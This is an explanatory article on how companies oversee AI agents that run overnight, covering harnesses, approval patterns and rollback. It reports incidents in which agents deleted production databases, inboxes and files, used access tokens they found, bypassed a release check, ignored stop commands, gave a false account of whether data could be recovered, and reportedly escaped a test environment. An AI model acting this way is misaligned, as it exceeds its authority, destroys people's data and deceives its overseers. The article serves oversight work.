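# Supervising AI agents that run around the clock in companies: who watches them and how mistakes are caught

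## What does it mean to run agents around the clock, and what has to be supervised?

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a command line, a database or an email account. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers and change records. An agent needs no prompting between steps, so its user can start it in the evening and collect the result in the morning. Work that continues while no person is following the steps is called unattended operation. People supervise it largely through what they set up before they leave and what they examine when they return, while software monitors the agent in between.

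Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, runs research agents this way to try to raise its driving software's scores on internal tests (Vorwerck, 2026, *Running auto mode in production*). The agents run in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. One engineer started an agent at 10 p.m., and it ran until 5 a.m. and left three pull requests, which are proposed code changes awaiting approval.

### One night's work, step by step

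During those seven hours, the agent repeated a short cycle many times. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle for Codex, OpenAI's equivalent agent, and Claude Code follows the same outline. First, the software around the model assembles a text containing standing instructions, a list of available tools, a note of the folder the agent is working in, and the user's request. This text is the agent's context, and the model has only the context and what it learned in training to work from.

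The model responds either with a message to the user or with a tool call, which is a single action such as running a command or opening a file. The software carries out the call, adds the result to the end of the text and sends all of the text back to the model. This repeats until the model returns a message without a tool call. A single request can take hundreds of tool calls.

In a run like Nuro's, the model might start with a call that opens the list of cases the driving software missed. It uses the list to draft a change, then makes another call to run an experiment. The score is added to the model's context, and the model uses it to draft the next change. Nuro picks tasks with a score so that every experiment shows whether the last change helped or hurt. Another team at the company has agents reduce a program's memory use, which also gives a clear number, but an agent drafting replies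 to complaints gets no such score.

Each model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a Codex run passes a set length, the software replaces its history with a shorter version. By its seventh hour, an agent may be working from a summary of what happened in the first hour.

An agent's tool call can change a file or send a message before anyone has read its output. A chatbot's wrong answer does little harm until someone acts on it, because the chatbot only returns text.

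Companies have run software overnight for decades, from backups to payroll. According to Luo and Leon-Garcia's *Agent-Native Applications* (2026), agents differ in who decides the logic and when. Programmers write the rules of ordinary software in advance, and it normally stays within them. An agent's actions come from a range of probable responses to whatever is in its context, and the rare ones include using tools unsafely and disclosing private data.

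A script that submits receipts for an expense claim will report an error and stop if a hotel charge exceeds the nightly limit. In an example from Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice*, an agent might instead ask whether to fetch the company's expense policy from a shared drive, read it, and try again. The agent is useful because it can take steps that nobody wrote beforehand, but the same freedom would let it split the bill into two amounts below the limit. A supervisor who looked only at the end result would see an accepted claim in both cases, so Luo and Leon-Garcia want the intermediate steps governed as well as the final output.

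### The harness, and where people stand

The harness is everything around the model that makes it an agent: tools, instructions, permissions, tests and logs. Anthropic uses the word only for instructions and guardrails, and counts the tools and the surrounding computer environment separately. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026), a review of how developers build these systems, uses a definition closer to the broad one given here. In that review, the harness also limits steps, time and spending so that a run can't go on forever.

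Another limit applies to subagents, which are agents that another agent starts to do part of its task. Without this limit, agents can keep starting more agents until the budget runs out. Subagents also make the night's work harder to review in the morning, because several may have worked in parallel rather than in a single sequence.

A guardrail is a rule or check, enforced outside the model, that limits what an agent can do or what output the company accepts. Enforcing it outside the model matters because the model may fail to follow an instruction in its context not to delete files, while a setting that blocks delete commands works whatever the model produces. Nuro's engineers use such settings to block commands that erase a folder and everything in it.

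According to Bolin, the restricted area in which Codex runs commands covers only the command-line tool that Codex supplies, and tools that a company connects from elsewhere have to enforce their own limits. A company that connects its customer database therefore cannot assume that Codex's built-in protection covers it.

With a human in the loop, a person approves actions before they happen, usually by answering permission prompts. With a human on the loop, the agent proceeds while a person watches and can step in. Users tend to move from approving to watching as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of Claude Code switched off step-by-step approval entirely in roughly 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of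 turns against 5% for new users. A turn is everything the agent does between a user's message and its reply. Anthropic takes the interruptions as a sign of active monitoring, which is plausible when someone is at the screen, but when nobody is there overnight, permission prompts go unanswered and nobody interrupts the agent.

Kief Morris of the software consultancy Thoughtworks gives "on the loop" another meaning. In *Humans and Agents in Software Engineering Loops*, Morris (2026) applies the phrase to people who build and improve the harness. A person in the loop corrects bad code, while a person on the loop changes the specification or quality check that let it through. This meaning fits night work better because the change keeps working while the person who made it is asleep.

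### Where a mistake can be caught

Adobe uses agents to build and verify the pricing and promotional pages of its website for more than 90 countries and in more than 30 languages. Engineers receive the finished work as pull requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). If an agent doing this kind of work built two hundred pages from an outdated price list, the company would have five chances to catch the error.

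The company could catch the mistake in the context. If whoever maintains the agent's source material removes the old list before the run begins, the agent never produces the wrong page. Prompt injection also enters through the context. An outsider plants instructions in material the agent reads, such as an email with instructions to forward other messages to a stranger. In both cases, the simplest remedy is to keep the text away from the model.

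The next chance to catch a mistake comes just before an action, when a person or a program examines a tool call and can refuse it. This works well against a command that would delete the price database but poorly against the wrong price, because saving a page to the right folder is the agent's job, and the call looks the same whichever figure the page contains.

Checking the finished output works much better for this error. A test can compare every price on the new pages with the billing system, and an engineer can read the pull request. For either check to work, the pages have to be kept somewhere harmless until it is done.

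If the pages have gone live, there is still a record of what the agent did. A well-built harness logs each model call and tool call, and Zhou and colleagues add traces that link an action to what led to it. A monitor, a system that reads this record and raises an alert when something looks wrong, might flag that the agent opened a file dated last year. Some customers may have seen the wrong price by then, but the company can still use the record to find the other pages that came from the same list.

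The last possibility is that the agent finds two price lists that disagree, stops, and asks a person which to use. This is called escalation: an agent or a monitor passes a decision or a problem to someone who can settle it. Escalation can happen at any point in the run, but only if the model or the harness detects the conflict, so an agent that has found only the old list has no reason to ask.

Later chances to catch a mistake are worth less if the company can't undo the action. In its usage study, Anthropic classed 0.8% of agents' actions as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. That is about eight thousand actions in a sample of nearly a million tool calls. A log can only record the harm from such actions, but a check on the context, a check before the action or a timely handover can prevent it.

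### Three patterns of oversight

Zhou and colleagues describe three arrangements as common in working systems. The first is approval before execution, where the agent waits for a person's approval before every action that could matter. The second is review after execution, where the agent acts, then presents the results for inspection before committing them or continuing. The third is escalation on a trigger, where the agent runs by itself until a risk signal appears, such as sensitive data, an irreversible operation or low confidence, and then stops for a person to step in.

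An agent that needs approval at 11 p.m. sits idle until somebody arrives at work. Review after execution lets the agent keep working overnight, but in the morning the reviewer may find more finished work than there is time to read. Escalation lets most of the night's work proceed, provided the trigger fires when it should and the alert reaches someone who is awake.

In practice, people mix them. The engineer behind Nuro's seven-hour run had earlier built a prototype in which a small AI model checked each pending action, approved the routine 90%, and sent anything sensitive to a person over Slack. He shelved it when Claude Code added its own automated approval check. His overnight agents now leave pull requests for review, but when an agent reviews a pull request on his behalf, he reads each review before it goes out. Zhou and colleagues likewise treat autonomy as a setting of the harness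 that an organisation can adjust for each task and tool.

Singapore's digital regulator, IMDA, recommends basing the level of human oversight on the consequences of an agent's actions. Its framework asks organisations to define checkpoints that require human approval, for instance before high-stakes or irreversible actions. It also asks them to audit the human oversight regularly, because people tend to trust automated output too readily, a tendency that matters more as agents improve.

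### How much work runs unattended

Most agent work is still short and involves a person in some way. In Anthropic's data from the winter of 2025–26, the median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October and January, then shortened slightly. Among tool calls from companies that build their own agents on Anthropic's models, 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. The rest had no visible human involvement, although Anthropic cannot see reviews done later inside a customer's own systems.

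Agent use is heavier inside the AI laboratories. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) measured how long Codex worked for OpenAI's staff. On 11 June 2026, the median employee had it running for 2.5 hours. Employees at the 99th percentile reached about 71 hours of agent work in an average day, equivalent to three agents running nonstop. Outside OpenAI, two-thirds of users on company accounts never ran two agents at once during the week of the study. OpenAI's staff have no usage limits and know the tools unusually well, so their habits may show how other firms will use agents later, but they are not representative of those firms.

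Both data sets also leave out jobs that start and finish with nobody present, which are part of what matters most here. The Codex figures exclude runs started by a batch script, and the Claude Code durations cover only interactive sessions. Some unattended jobs are routine. At Gusto, which sells software to small businesses, unattended agents compile daily notes from the company's code, chat and project-tracking systems. At the other extreme, OpenAI's *Run long horizon tasks with Codex* describes a single experimental run that lasted about 25 hours and produced some 30,000 lines of code.

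Survey data give a rough idea of how many companies let agents change live systems without a person looking first, or plan to. *Share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes falls* (Plumb, 2026) reports on the August wave of a survey by the technology outlet VentureBeat. Of respondents whose organisations deploy autonomous agents, 56% said that they already let some changes to live systems go ahead on automated checks alone, or were preparing to within a year. In July the figure was 75%. A fall of 19 points in a month is probably too fast to be purely a change of policy, and both figures combine firms that do this today with firms that only plan to.

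## What goes wrong when agents run unattended, and can it be undone?

An agent can do serious damage while carrying out an ordinary request. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists four reasons an agent might take a harmful action: it is overeager, it makes an honest mistake, a prompt injection has hijacked it, or the model is misaligned. The automated approval check it describes is meant to block a harmful action whatever the cause. The cause matters more to a company trying to prevent the next incident, because a rule that stops an overeager agent may not stop one that is mistaken about the facts.

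### The four causes

An overeager agent understands the user's goal but takes a step towards it that the user wouldn't approve. Anthropic keeps an internal log of its agents' misbehaviour and has published examples adapted from it. In one, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", which are separate lines of work on the same code. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, selected some by a pattern in their names and issued a command to delete them, although the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine. Another agent met a login error and began searching configuration files for other access tokens, which programs use in place of passwords. When a safety check stopped an agent from releasing some software, the agent reran the command with an option that skips the check.

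A resourceful engineer might do any of these things, which is why Anthropic finds overeager actions tricky to catch. A monitor has no hostile reasoning to detect, because the agent is solving problems sensibly but going beyond what the user authorised. Anthropic also blames overeagerness for an agent that uploaded an engineer's token to an internal computing cluster, and for attempts to restructure a production database, meaning a live one that a business and its customers depend on.

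In an honest mistake, the agent misjudges how much an action will affect. It might think a shared resource is a test copy, or that a colleague's branch is its own. In the closest example from the log, a user said "cancel my job", meaning a program running on shared computers. The agent searched the cluster, chose the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, even though that job could have belonged to someone else. The agent was also somewhat overeager, since it could have asked which job the user meant.

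TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes a clearer example from September 2026. A developer asked a Claude Code agent to repair copies of some software for analysing stock-options data and leave the originals alone. Ten of the eleven repair jobs went well. The last one involved clearing out an old test folder that contained 614 "junctions", which look like ordinary folders in Windows but point to another place on the computer. The cleanup followed them into the developer's live files and deleted 48,218 of them in under two minutes. The agent was already trying to spare the originals, so repeating that instruction more firmly would have changed nothing, but a note explaining the junctions might have helped.

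Unlike a prompt injection, which comes from an outsider, misalignment usually means that the model pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote in its post that it hadn't seen this in practice, but OpenAI later disclosed, in July 2026, that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked other systems, unnoticed for two months. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* adds that Anthropic and Meta have since reported smaller cases.

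### Replit and the code freeze

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with an agent from Replit, a platform for creating software by describing it. The agent had permission to write and change the app. Lemkin then declared a freeze, during which the agent was not supposed to change anything. According to SaaStr, the instructions included eleven warnings in capital letters.

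Tom's Hardware reports that on the ninth day of the project, Lemkin discovered that the agent had deleted the live database. The database had held 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles. According to SaaStr, some database queries had come back empty, and the agent responded by running destructive commands. Those commands reached live data because Replit then used a single database for both development and the working app, though SaaStr's team had assumed there were two.

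The agent then told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback was impossible. According to Vanlightly, an engineer who wrote about the case, Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and recovered the data. SaaStr calls the false statement a lie. A Replit spokesperson, quoted in IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?*, said that the agent had hallucinated, meaning that it made a false claim with no basis. SaaStr also reports that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, which favours the spokesperson's explanation but doesn't address SaaStr's other complaint, that the agent tried to conceal the deletion. Either way, if Lemkin had believed the agent, he would have given up data that still existed.

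Within 72 hours Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company would separate development databases from production ones and keep the agent in development by default. It would also add a one-click restore, give the agent the missing documentation, and offer a planning mode in which users can discuss the work without risking changes to it. Replit now gives each published app its own production database.

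SaaStr welcomed the changes but pointed out that none of them truly enforces a freeze. Lemkin's freeze was only written instructions in the agent's context, and nothing outside the model blocked the commands that broke it. With separate databases, an agent that ignores a freeze can still damage the code, but by default it can no longer access the customer records.

### Amazon's coding tool and the 13-hour outage

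In December 2025 a service of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, failed in one of its regions in mainland China. The Financial Times later reported that the outage lasted 13 hours and that Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, caused it. According to the account relayed in CRN's *AWS Outage Was 'Not AI' Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*, engineers had let Kiro make changes, and the agent decided to delete and re-create the environment, the computing resources and settings that a service runs on.

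In a published rebuttal, Amazon attributes the interruption to user error, specifically a misconfigured role (a set of permissions). According to The Decoder, the company told the newspaper that the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected. Only AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, went down, in one of 39 regions, and Amazon says no customer contacted it about the problem. Amazon calls the event brief but gives no duration, so the 13-hour figure rests on the newspaper's unnamed sources. Amazon also doesn't say in its post who noticed the failure or what Kiro did.

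It is also unclear what the engineer had authorised. An Amazon spokesperson said in a statement quoted in PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool* that, by default, Kiro asks for permission before taking any action. If the newspaper's version is right, either someone approved the deletion or someone had already changed the default.

Amazon described the AI tool's involvement as a coincidence, since the same thing could happen with any developer tool or by hand. Gizmodo replied that a person could have made the same error, but in this case a person didn't. The two explanations are compatible, because excess permissions would explain how the agent was able to delete the environment, and its own choice would explain why it did. It is unclear whether an engineer with the same permissions would have been as likely to do so. Amazon says it has seen no evidence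 that mistakes are more common with AI tools, but outsiders cannot check this. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* describes this as a general problem, because incident reports rely largely on public information, which leaves out material such as the agent's reasoning.

Afterwards Amazon required peer review for access to production systems and added other safeguards that it didn't describe. Peer review makes sense under either account, because a second engineer who questions the access might stop an overeager agent or a careless colleague.

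### The OpenClaw agent and the inbox

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, works on making AI systems do what people intend. In February 2026 Yue was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to sort email. It ran on a Mac mini at or near Yue's home, and Yue could message it by phone. Yue told it to look through the inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but not to act until told.

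This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. On the real one, the agent began deleting messages in bulk. Yue noticed and sent commands to stop from the phone, but the deletions continued. "I had to RUN to my Mac mini like I was defusing a bomb," Yue wrote in a post reproduced in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. Killing the processes on the machine stopped the agent, but hundreds of emails were already gone. Windows Central doesn't say how long the agent ran.

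Yue attributed the deletions to compaction, the summarising of a history that has grown too long. The real inbox was large enough to trigger it, and the summary left out the instruction to wait. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, instead describes an agent that ignored the user's safety rule. That would call for better training or a firmer guardrail, but if the model never received the rule, the harness needs to keep the rule in the model's context. Yue's explanation fits the weeks of success on a small inbox, but Yue wasn't certain of it. Before the incident, Yue had deleted all the instructions to be proactive that were easy to find, and wondered whether one had survived.

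If compaction was the cause, the case does not fit neatly into any of Anthropic's four categories. The agent exceeded its authority, as an overeager agent would, but only because the software around it had discarded the limit. The failed stop commands also suggest a problem with that software. A message asking an agent to stop is just more text for it to interpret, whereas ending its process on the host machine works whatever the model does next.

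Windows Central describes only one change afterwards. The agent apologised and said it had saved a rule to its memory: show the plan, get approval, then act. A saved rule may last longer than a remark in a conversation if the software reloads it after each compaction. But it is an instruction, not a guardrail, so the agent could still delete email without approval.

### PocketOS and the nine-second deletion

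The best-documented case from later in 2026 has two published accounts, one from each company involved. PocketOS makes booking software for car-rental firms. Its agent ran in Cursor, a coding tool, on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a test version of the live system, when it ran into a mismatch in its login credentials.

Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* describes what happened next from the perspective of Railway, the cloud provider that hosted the data. The agent found a Railway access token in a file on the user's machine and used it to delete a storage volume, apparently to fix the mismatch. The volume held the production database. The token carried the widest access Railway offers, and Railway's system treated the request like any other from an authorised program.

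The deletion took nine seconds, according to PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane, whose account Information Age reports. Crane hadn't known that the recent backups were in the same volume, and the newest copy he could find was three months old. Bookings and customer sign-ups from those three months appeared to be lost. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage. Railway eventually recovered the recent data. Abdelwahab explains that Railway's system had deleted the backups' entries along with the volume, which made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway also keeps disaster-recovery copies at another site.

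Crane and Railway disagreed about responsibility. Crane considered Railway's failures arguably worse than Cursor's because they were built into Railway's architecture. Some readers blamed PocketOS for giving the agent too much access, but Crane replied that the agent had found the access itself. An agent in Anthropic's log behaved the same way when it hit a login error and went looking for other tokens.

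Railway's main change was to apply its 48-hour delay on deleting volumes to requests sent by programs. Previously, those requests deleted a volume immediately and permanently, while people who used the website had 48 hours to change their minds. Backups now have the same delay. Railway also plans to make it clearer how much access each token gives.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent produced what he called a written confession, listing the safety rules it had broken. Such statements are weak evidence because the model writes them after the event from the text available to it. Replit's agent, for example, was wrong about the state of its user's data. A confession can help investigators decide where to look in the logs, which record the command that ran and the token it used.

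### Why it is worse when nobody is there

Lemkin and Yue were both in contact with their agents when things went wrong. Someone watching would have made little difference to the deletion itself at PocketOS, which took a single request, or to the one through the Windows junctions, which removed more than 400 files a second, because people can rarely interrupt anything that fast. Having no one watching matters more when an error unfolds over many steps, and in the hours after a fast one.

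Some errors repeat because a wrong assumption about one item usually carries over to the next, and an agent working through a list will keep acting on it until the list ends. Yue lost hundreds of emails rather than the whole inbox because someone was awake and close enough to run to the computer and stop the agent. At 2 a.m., the same fault could have continued through every message the agent could reach.

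Errors also compound because each step starts from the results of the last. Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, argues that harmful outcomes can result from a chain of operations that each look plausible. A user might approve 47 of them without knowing where they lead. In Huang's reading of the Replit case, Lemkin authorised a task, the agent made its decisions one operation at a time, and no part of the system checked whether the whole sequence was what he had wanted. This explains slow failures better than fast ones like the one at PocketOS, where a confirmation step on a single request could have prevented everything that followed.

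Abdelwahab observes that a person who notices a mistake stops and asks for help, while an agent tends to keep going and may make the mistake worse while trying to fix it. However, the agent that deleted the 48,218 files did alert its user, addressing him by name and telling him to stop and read because it had broken something. Such an alert is useful during the working day, but at 3 a.m. it sits unread, and any other agents using those files carry on unless the harness pauses them.

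The risk grows when the agent's job is to repair live systems. Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, discusses a proposal by Boris Tane, who has founded a company on the idea that agents should be the first to respond when software fails at night. The agent would investigate, fix what it could, and wake a person only for problems it couldn't solve. Hochstein compares this to automating a control system with perhaps the most complex software people have ever built. The agent might misdiagnose a fault and apply the wrong fix, whose effects would then look like further symptoms. Under Tane's rule, it would call a person only after recognising that it was stuck. However, an engineer woken at 3 a.m. is slow and makes mistakes too, so judging the proposal requires comparing error rates, which can't be determined from Tane's argument or the incidents above.

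Delay also makes mistakes harder to repair. If an agent corrupts a customer table at 11 p.m. and someone notices at once, restoring the table takes a few minutes. By 8 a.m. the table may contain nine hours of genuine orders mixed with the bad records. Restoring the 11 p.m. version would delete those orders, so an engineer has to separate them from the bad records by hand.

### What a company can undo

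A mistake is easy to reverse when the company controls the affected system and has a copy of it from before the mistake. Most code meets both conditions. Programmers keep it in version control, which stores every earlier version, so restoring yesterday's file takes one command. Databases, settings and customer records need more preparation.

A checkpoint is a saved state of a project that a user can return to. Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* explains that the company's agent creates them, for example, after finishing a feature or before trying to fix a critical problem. Each checkpoint includes the project's files, settings and database contents, as well as the conversation with the agent. Restoring the earlier conversation is useful because an agent that kept its old context might repeat the reasoning that led to the error.

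Rolling back on Replit removes all work done after the checkpoint, including good work, but by default it doesn't change the database. A user has to select the development database separately to include it. The production database has a different procedure, point-in-time restore, which returns it to its state at a chosen time. Clicking "rollback" the morning after an accident therefore doesn't bring back customer data. According to Replit's *Data recovery*, customers on the Core plan can use point-in-time restore to go back seven days.

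Snapshots, which are copies of a system's state at one moment, work in a similar way for systems that the agent's own platform doesn't control. In August 2025 the security company Rubrik released a feature that takes snapshots of the systems its customers' agents work on and can reverse an agent's changes to files, databases, configurations and code, IT Brew reports. A company can still lose anything that changed between the last snapshot and the mistake, so the potential loss depends on how often snapshots are taken.

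A holding area keeps new material apart from the real records until someone has looked at it. CJ Combs, a consultant at the firm Columbus, set one up for a cleaning company whose employees upload forms when they finish a job. An agent decides whether each form updates an existing record or needs a new one. A wrong decision could overwrite a good record and affect what people are paid. Combs added another agent that collects new records in a temporary space and checks for duplicates and signs of overwriting. An employee gets a notification and can undo the change. This suits overnight work because the forms can wait until morning without holding up the agent.

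Railway holds deletions for 48 hours before they become permanent, but the delay needs to last until people are back at work. If an agent deletes a volume at 6 p.m. on a Friday, the 48 hours run out at 6 p.m. on Sunday, before anyone has returned to the office. Companies whose agents work through the weekend would need a longer delay or somebody to read the alerts.

Avinash Rajeev of the consultancy PwC prefers to let an agent plan the work and track its progress but have an ordinary script, which does the same thing every time, make the change. To close dormant accounts, for instance, the script would disable specific accounts, record what it had changed, and write an "undo file" containing either the original state or the exact steps needed to restore it. This gives up some of the flexibility that makes agents useful, but the company knows before the run starts how to reverse each change.

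All of these methods depend on the earlier copy surviving the accident. At PocketOS, the backups were on the same volume as the database. The developer with the junctions had used version control but kept its history on the same computer, so the cleanup destroyed the stored versions along with the files, leaving a list of file names without their contents. A copy on a remote server that the agent had no permission to delete would have limited either case to a short interruption.

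A separate backup also has to work. In October 2026 an agent reportedly deleted the finished edit of a season of Sweden's *The Challenge*, a television competition, weeks before its release. The programme director blamed a failed backup system for the loss, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*. The raw footage survived, but the editors have to cut the whole season again. TV4, the broadcaster, attributed the accident to "the human factor" and not to AI, much as Amazon had. A test restore before the agent got access to the server would have revealed the fault.

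### What stays done

Even restoring all the data doesn't make up for the time lost. PocketOS got its data back, but the rental firms had already gone more than a day without the system that held their bookings.

Other actions can't be reversed by restoring an earlier state, because they affect things the company doesn't control. Devvret Rishi, who runs Rubrik's AI business, names bank transfers and anything outside a company's "four walls of control" as harder to undo. A company can restore a database because it owns it, but it can't edit the records of the bank that received a transfer. It can ask for the money back, but that takes a new payment, which depends on the bank or the recipient, and the recipient may have spent the money.

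A sent email is also hard to undo, because the recipient's copy sits on a server the sender doesn't control and the recipient may act on it within minutes. If an agent emails two hundred customers the wrong price overnight, the company can send a correction in the morning, but some customers may already have ordered, and the company then has to decide whether to honour the price.

Leaked secrets need a different response. One action in Anthropic's log was an attempt to share a script through a public code-sharing site. Deleting a page there removes the original but not any copies people have made. If the agent has exposed a password or token, the company can cancel the old one and issue another, which makes the leaked copy useless. The company has no similar remedy if the agent leaks a customer's medical history or details of an unannounced product.

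For actions like these, only a safeguard that works before the agent acts gives complete protection. Combs also worked on an agent that books meetings for a sales team, where the risk was inviting the wrong person. The agent now shows an employee the proposed schedule and asks for confirmation, so an invitation drafted overnight isn't sent until someone has read it.

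## Who supervises the agents, and who answers for their mistakes?

Someone has to test the backups, set an agent's permissions and read the draft invitation before it goes out. Companies have begun to hire people for this work, though they haven't settled on job titles. Some of these people run existing agents and others introduce agents into a department. Large software companies also have teams that build the harness for everyone else.

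### The agent manager

*To Thrive in the AI Era, Companies Need Agent Managers* (Srinivasan and Wei, Harvard Business Review, February 2026) proposes a new kind of leader, the agent manager, who runs a set of agents, tracks their results and corrects them. The article compares the role to that of the product manager, which emerged with the software industry.

Their main example is Zach Stauber of Salesforce, which sells customer-management software. He manages agents that work in support, sales and marketing. According to Briefly's *To Thrive in the AI Era, Companies Need Agent Managers*, a digest of the article, Stauber starts work before the first support ticket of the day arrives. "I start and end my day in dashboards, scorecards, and agent observability monitoring," he says. Observability tools show what an agent did at each step and how well it performed. Stauber uses them to look for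 agents that are performing poorly and types of cases that keep going wrong.

PYMNTS's *Productivity Gains Rise When Companies Pair AI Agents With Strong Oversight* lists the duties from the same article more fully. An agent manager chooses performance measures tied to business results, checks output for accuracy and bias, audits decisions against company policy, and oversees retraining when performance drifts, or gradually worsens as conditions change. For example, a refund agent that was accurate in January could be wrong in March because the returns policy has changed, even if nobody has changed the software.

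Srinivasan and Wei want one person to hold these duties because responsibility is otherwise divided. When an agent makes a bad decision, the developer, the business unit, the IT department and the risk team may each have contributed, and each can reasonably blame the others. PocketOS and Railway had the same argument in public after the nine-second deletion.

A manager who works from dashboards sees only what the company measures. An AI support agent that closes tickets quickly by refusing valid refunds would look excellent on a chart of closing times. ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist?* recommends looking at complaints and corrections alongside speed. In the same article, Donna Wilczek of Basware, an invoicing-software company, suggests watching for problems that show up later, such as a rise in queries from suppliers.

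Some of the article's data come from Salesforce's own use of agents, as Beam AI notes, and Salesforce sells both agents and the tools for managing them. The article is good evidence that the job exists and of what one person does in it, but weaker evidence that other companies need someone to do it.

### The agent deployer

In a post on 14 April 2026, Aaron Levie, chief executive of the file-storage company Box, described the job of an "agent deployer", which starts before there is any agent to manage. Ray Data Co's *Aaron Levie — “The Agent Deployer” Role JD* (2026) reproduces the main passages. The deployer looks for work that agents could do much faster or in much larger volume, works out where the necessary data is, and redesigns the process around the agent. The deployer then gives the agent the right context and decides which steps should involve a person. Once the agent is working,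 the deployer runs it and tracks its results.

Levie also makes the deployer responsible for rerunning tests after any major change to the model or the data. Suppose a company tells its invoice agent to send anything over €5,000 to a person, and the agent does so reliably for months. After the company switches to a new model, the agent might treat two €3,000 invoices for the same job as separate and pay both. Nobody would have reason to check the instruction, since it hasn't changed, but rerunning old cases could expose the difference.

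Levie thinks every team will probably need at least one deployer, who might be a new hire or an existing employee whose job changes. They should be fairly technical, good at mapping processes and competent at business. They could report to IT, to an AI team or to their own department, with checks by a central team. Levie thinks the job would suit technical people early in their careers. That may be right for the mapping and testing, but a recent graduate may find it hard to tell a sales director that the agent has to stop.

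AI has created 13 new kinds of job at Box, Levie told The New York Times. PYMNTS's *Meet the Jobs That Didn’t Exist Before AI* (2026) reports that they include AI architects, engineers who automate business processes, and model evaluators, who are needed because the choice of model affects the work. Box also employs forward deployed engineers, who help customers get AI working in their operations. Across all employers, monthly job listings for forward deployed engineers rose by more than 800% between January and September 2025.

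Other companies report similar hiring. In a survey of 1,640 IT decision-makers for Box's *Capability* (2026), 44% said they were hiring people to configure, monitor and maintain agents within IT, and 31% said they were doing so within business functions. Box sells agent software and benefits if customers believe other companies are hiring for these roles, and "hiring" could mean one vacancy or fifty. Still, the larger figure for IT suggests that many companies are putting these people in IT, whereas Levie wanted them on every team.

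AI writes most of the software at Levie's own company, Box, but he told Reuters in April that Box couldn't risk dropping code review, as some startups boast of doing (CNA, *Box to launch Box Automate to speed up customers' business with AI*). He gave the example of an agent deleting a database by mistake, which would be serious for the large institutions that Box serves.

### Platform teams

Large software companies also have platform teams, which build the system that agents work in and rarely follow individual runs. Some call the result a software factory, in which agents take a request through design, code, tests and release with few human steps. Shrivu, in *Designing Software for Software Factories*, describes building one at an enterprise software company and defines the term strictly.

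A full factory has to handle many customer requests and bug reports at once, as they arrive, without a product manager or engineer first dividing them into manageable pieces. People review the work at certain stages and can stop the agent, but they don't steer it as it works. Each review has to change the factory as well as the code under review, so that reviewers gradually have less to correct. This resembles Morris's version of "on the loop", in which people improve the harness instead of fixing each output.

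Shrivu judges a factory by how long a request takes to reach customers, how much feedback reviewers give at each stage, and how often a request drops out and goes back to an engineer. A fall in feedback can mean that the code has improved or that reviewers have stopped reading carefully. Comparing the amount of feedback with the number of faults customers find would help to distinguish the two.

Startups usually can't afford a platform team. Shrivu advises them to buy a ready-made factory if they can, and to tell every engineer from the start that they are responsible for how agents work on their own systems. Established companies have older code, contractual obligations and little tolerance for outages, and Shrivu thinks they will probably do better to build a factory with one or more dedicated teams.

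Even a well-staffed platform team depends on other people for knowledge of each product. Agents in Shrivu's factory follow files that set out, among other things, which changes are routine and which need discussion first. Junior engineers, and sometimes more experienced ones, often don't know enough about the product and its future to write such a file. Shrivu therefore assigns each file to a group or to a single engineer who owns it from end to end.

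### Central team, business unit or every employee

A company could have one central team supervise all its agents, appoint a supervisor in each business unit, or expect employees to supervise the agents they start.

A central team is well placed to control what agents can access. It can give each agent its own credentials, keep logs in one format and make sure every agent has a working off switch. But it would struggle to notice that an agent has used last season's discount in Germany, because the page will still load and the tests will still pass. In the ITPro article, Janet Bastiman, chief data scientist at Napier AI, warns that a specialist who knows how to validate a model but doesn't understand the work it is automating could miss the most consequential change. A central team can also delay changes. If forty departments need its approval to alter an agent's instructions, some will wait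 and others will probably find a way round it.

A supervisor in the pricing department would know about the German discount. But each department then makes its own arrangements, and one may replace its agents' passwords daily while another never does. Problems between departments are also easy to miss. If a sales agent marks a customer as closed and a billing agent responds by cancelling the customer's service, both agents have done what their own supervisors expected. Nights are harder still, because a department with one supervisor has nobody on duty for most of the week.

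Expecting every employee to supervise costs the least to set up, and it puts the person who asked for the work in charge of checking it. But Ferrazzi and Smith argue in *Your AI agent can be a teammate* (2026) that most companies train employees to get more out of AI rather than to direct it. They run a coaching and research business, so they have an interest in saying so, but Deloitte's figures, discussed below, are consistent with their claim, since most companies have not redesigned jobs around AI at all.

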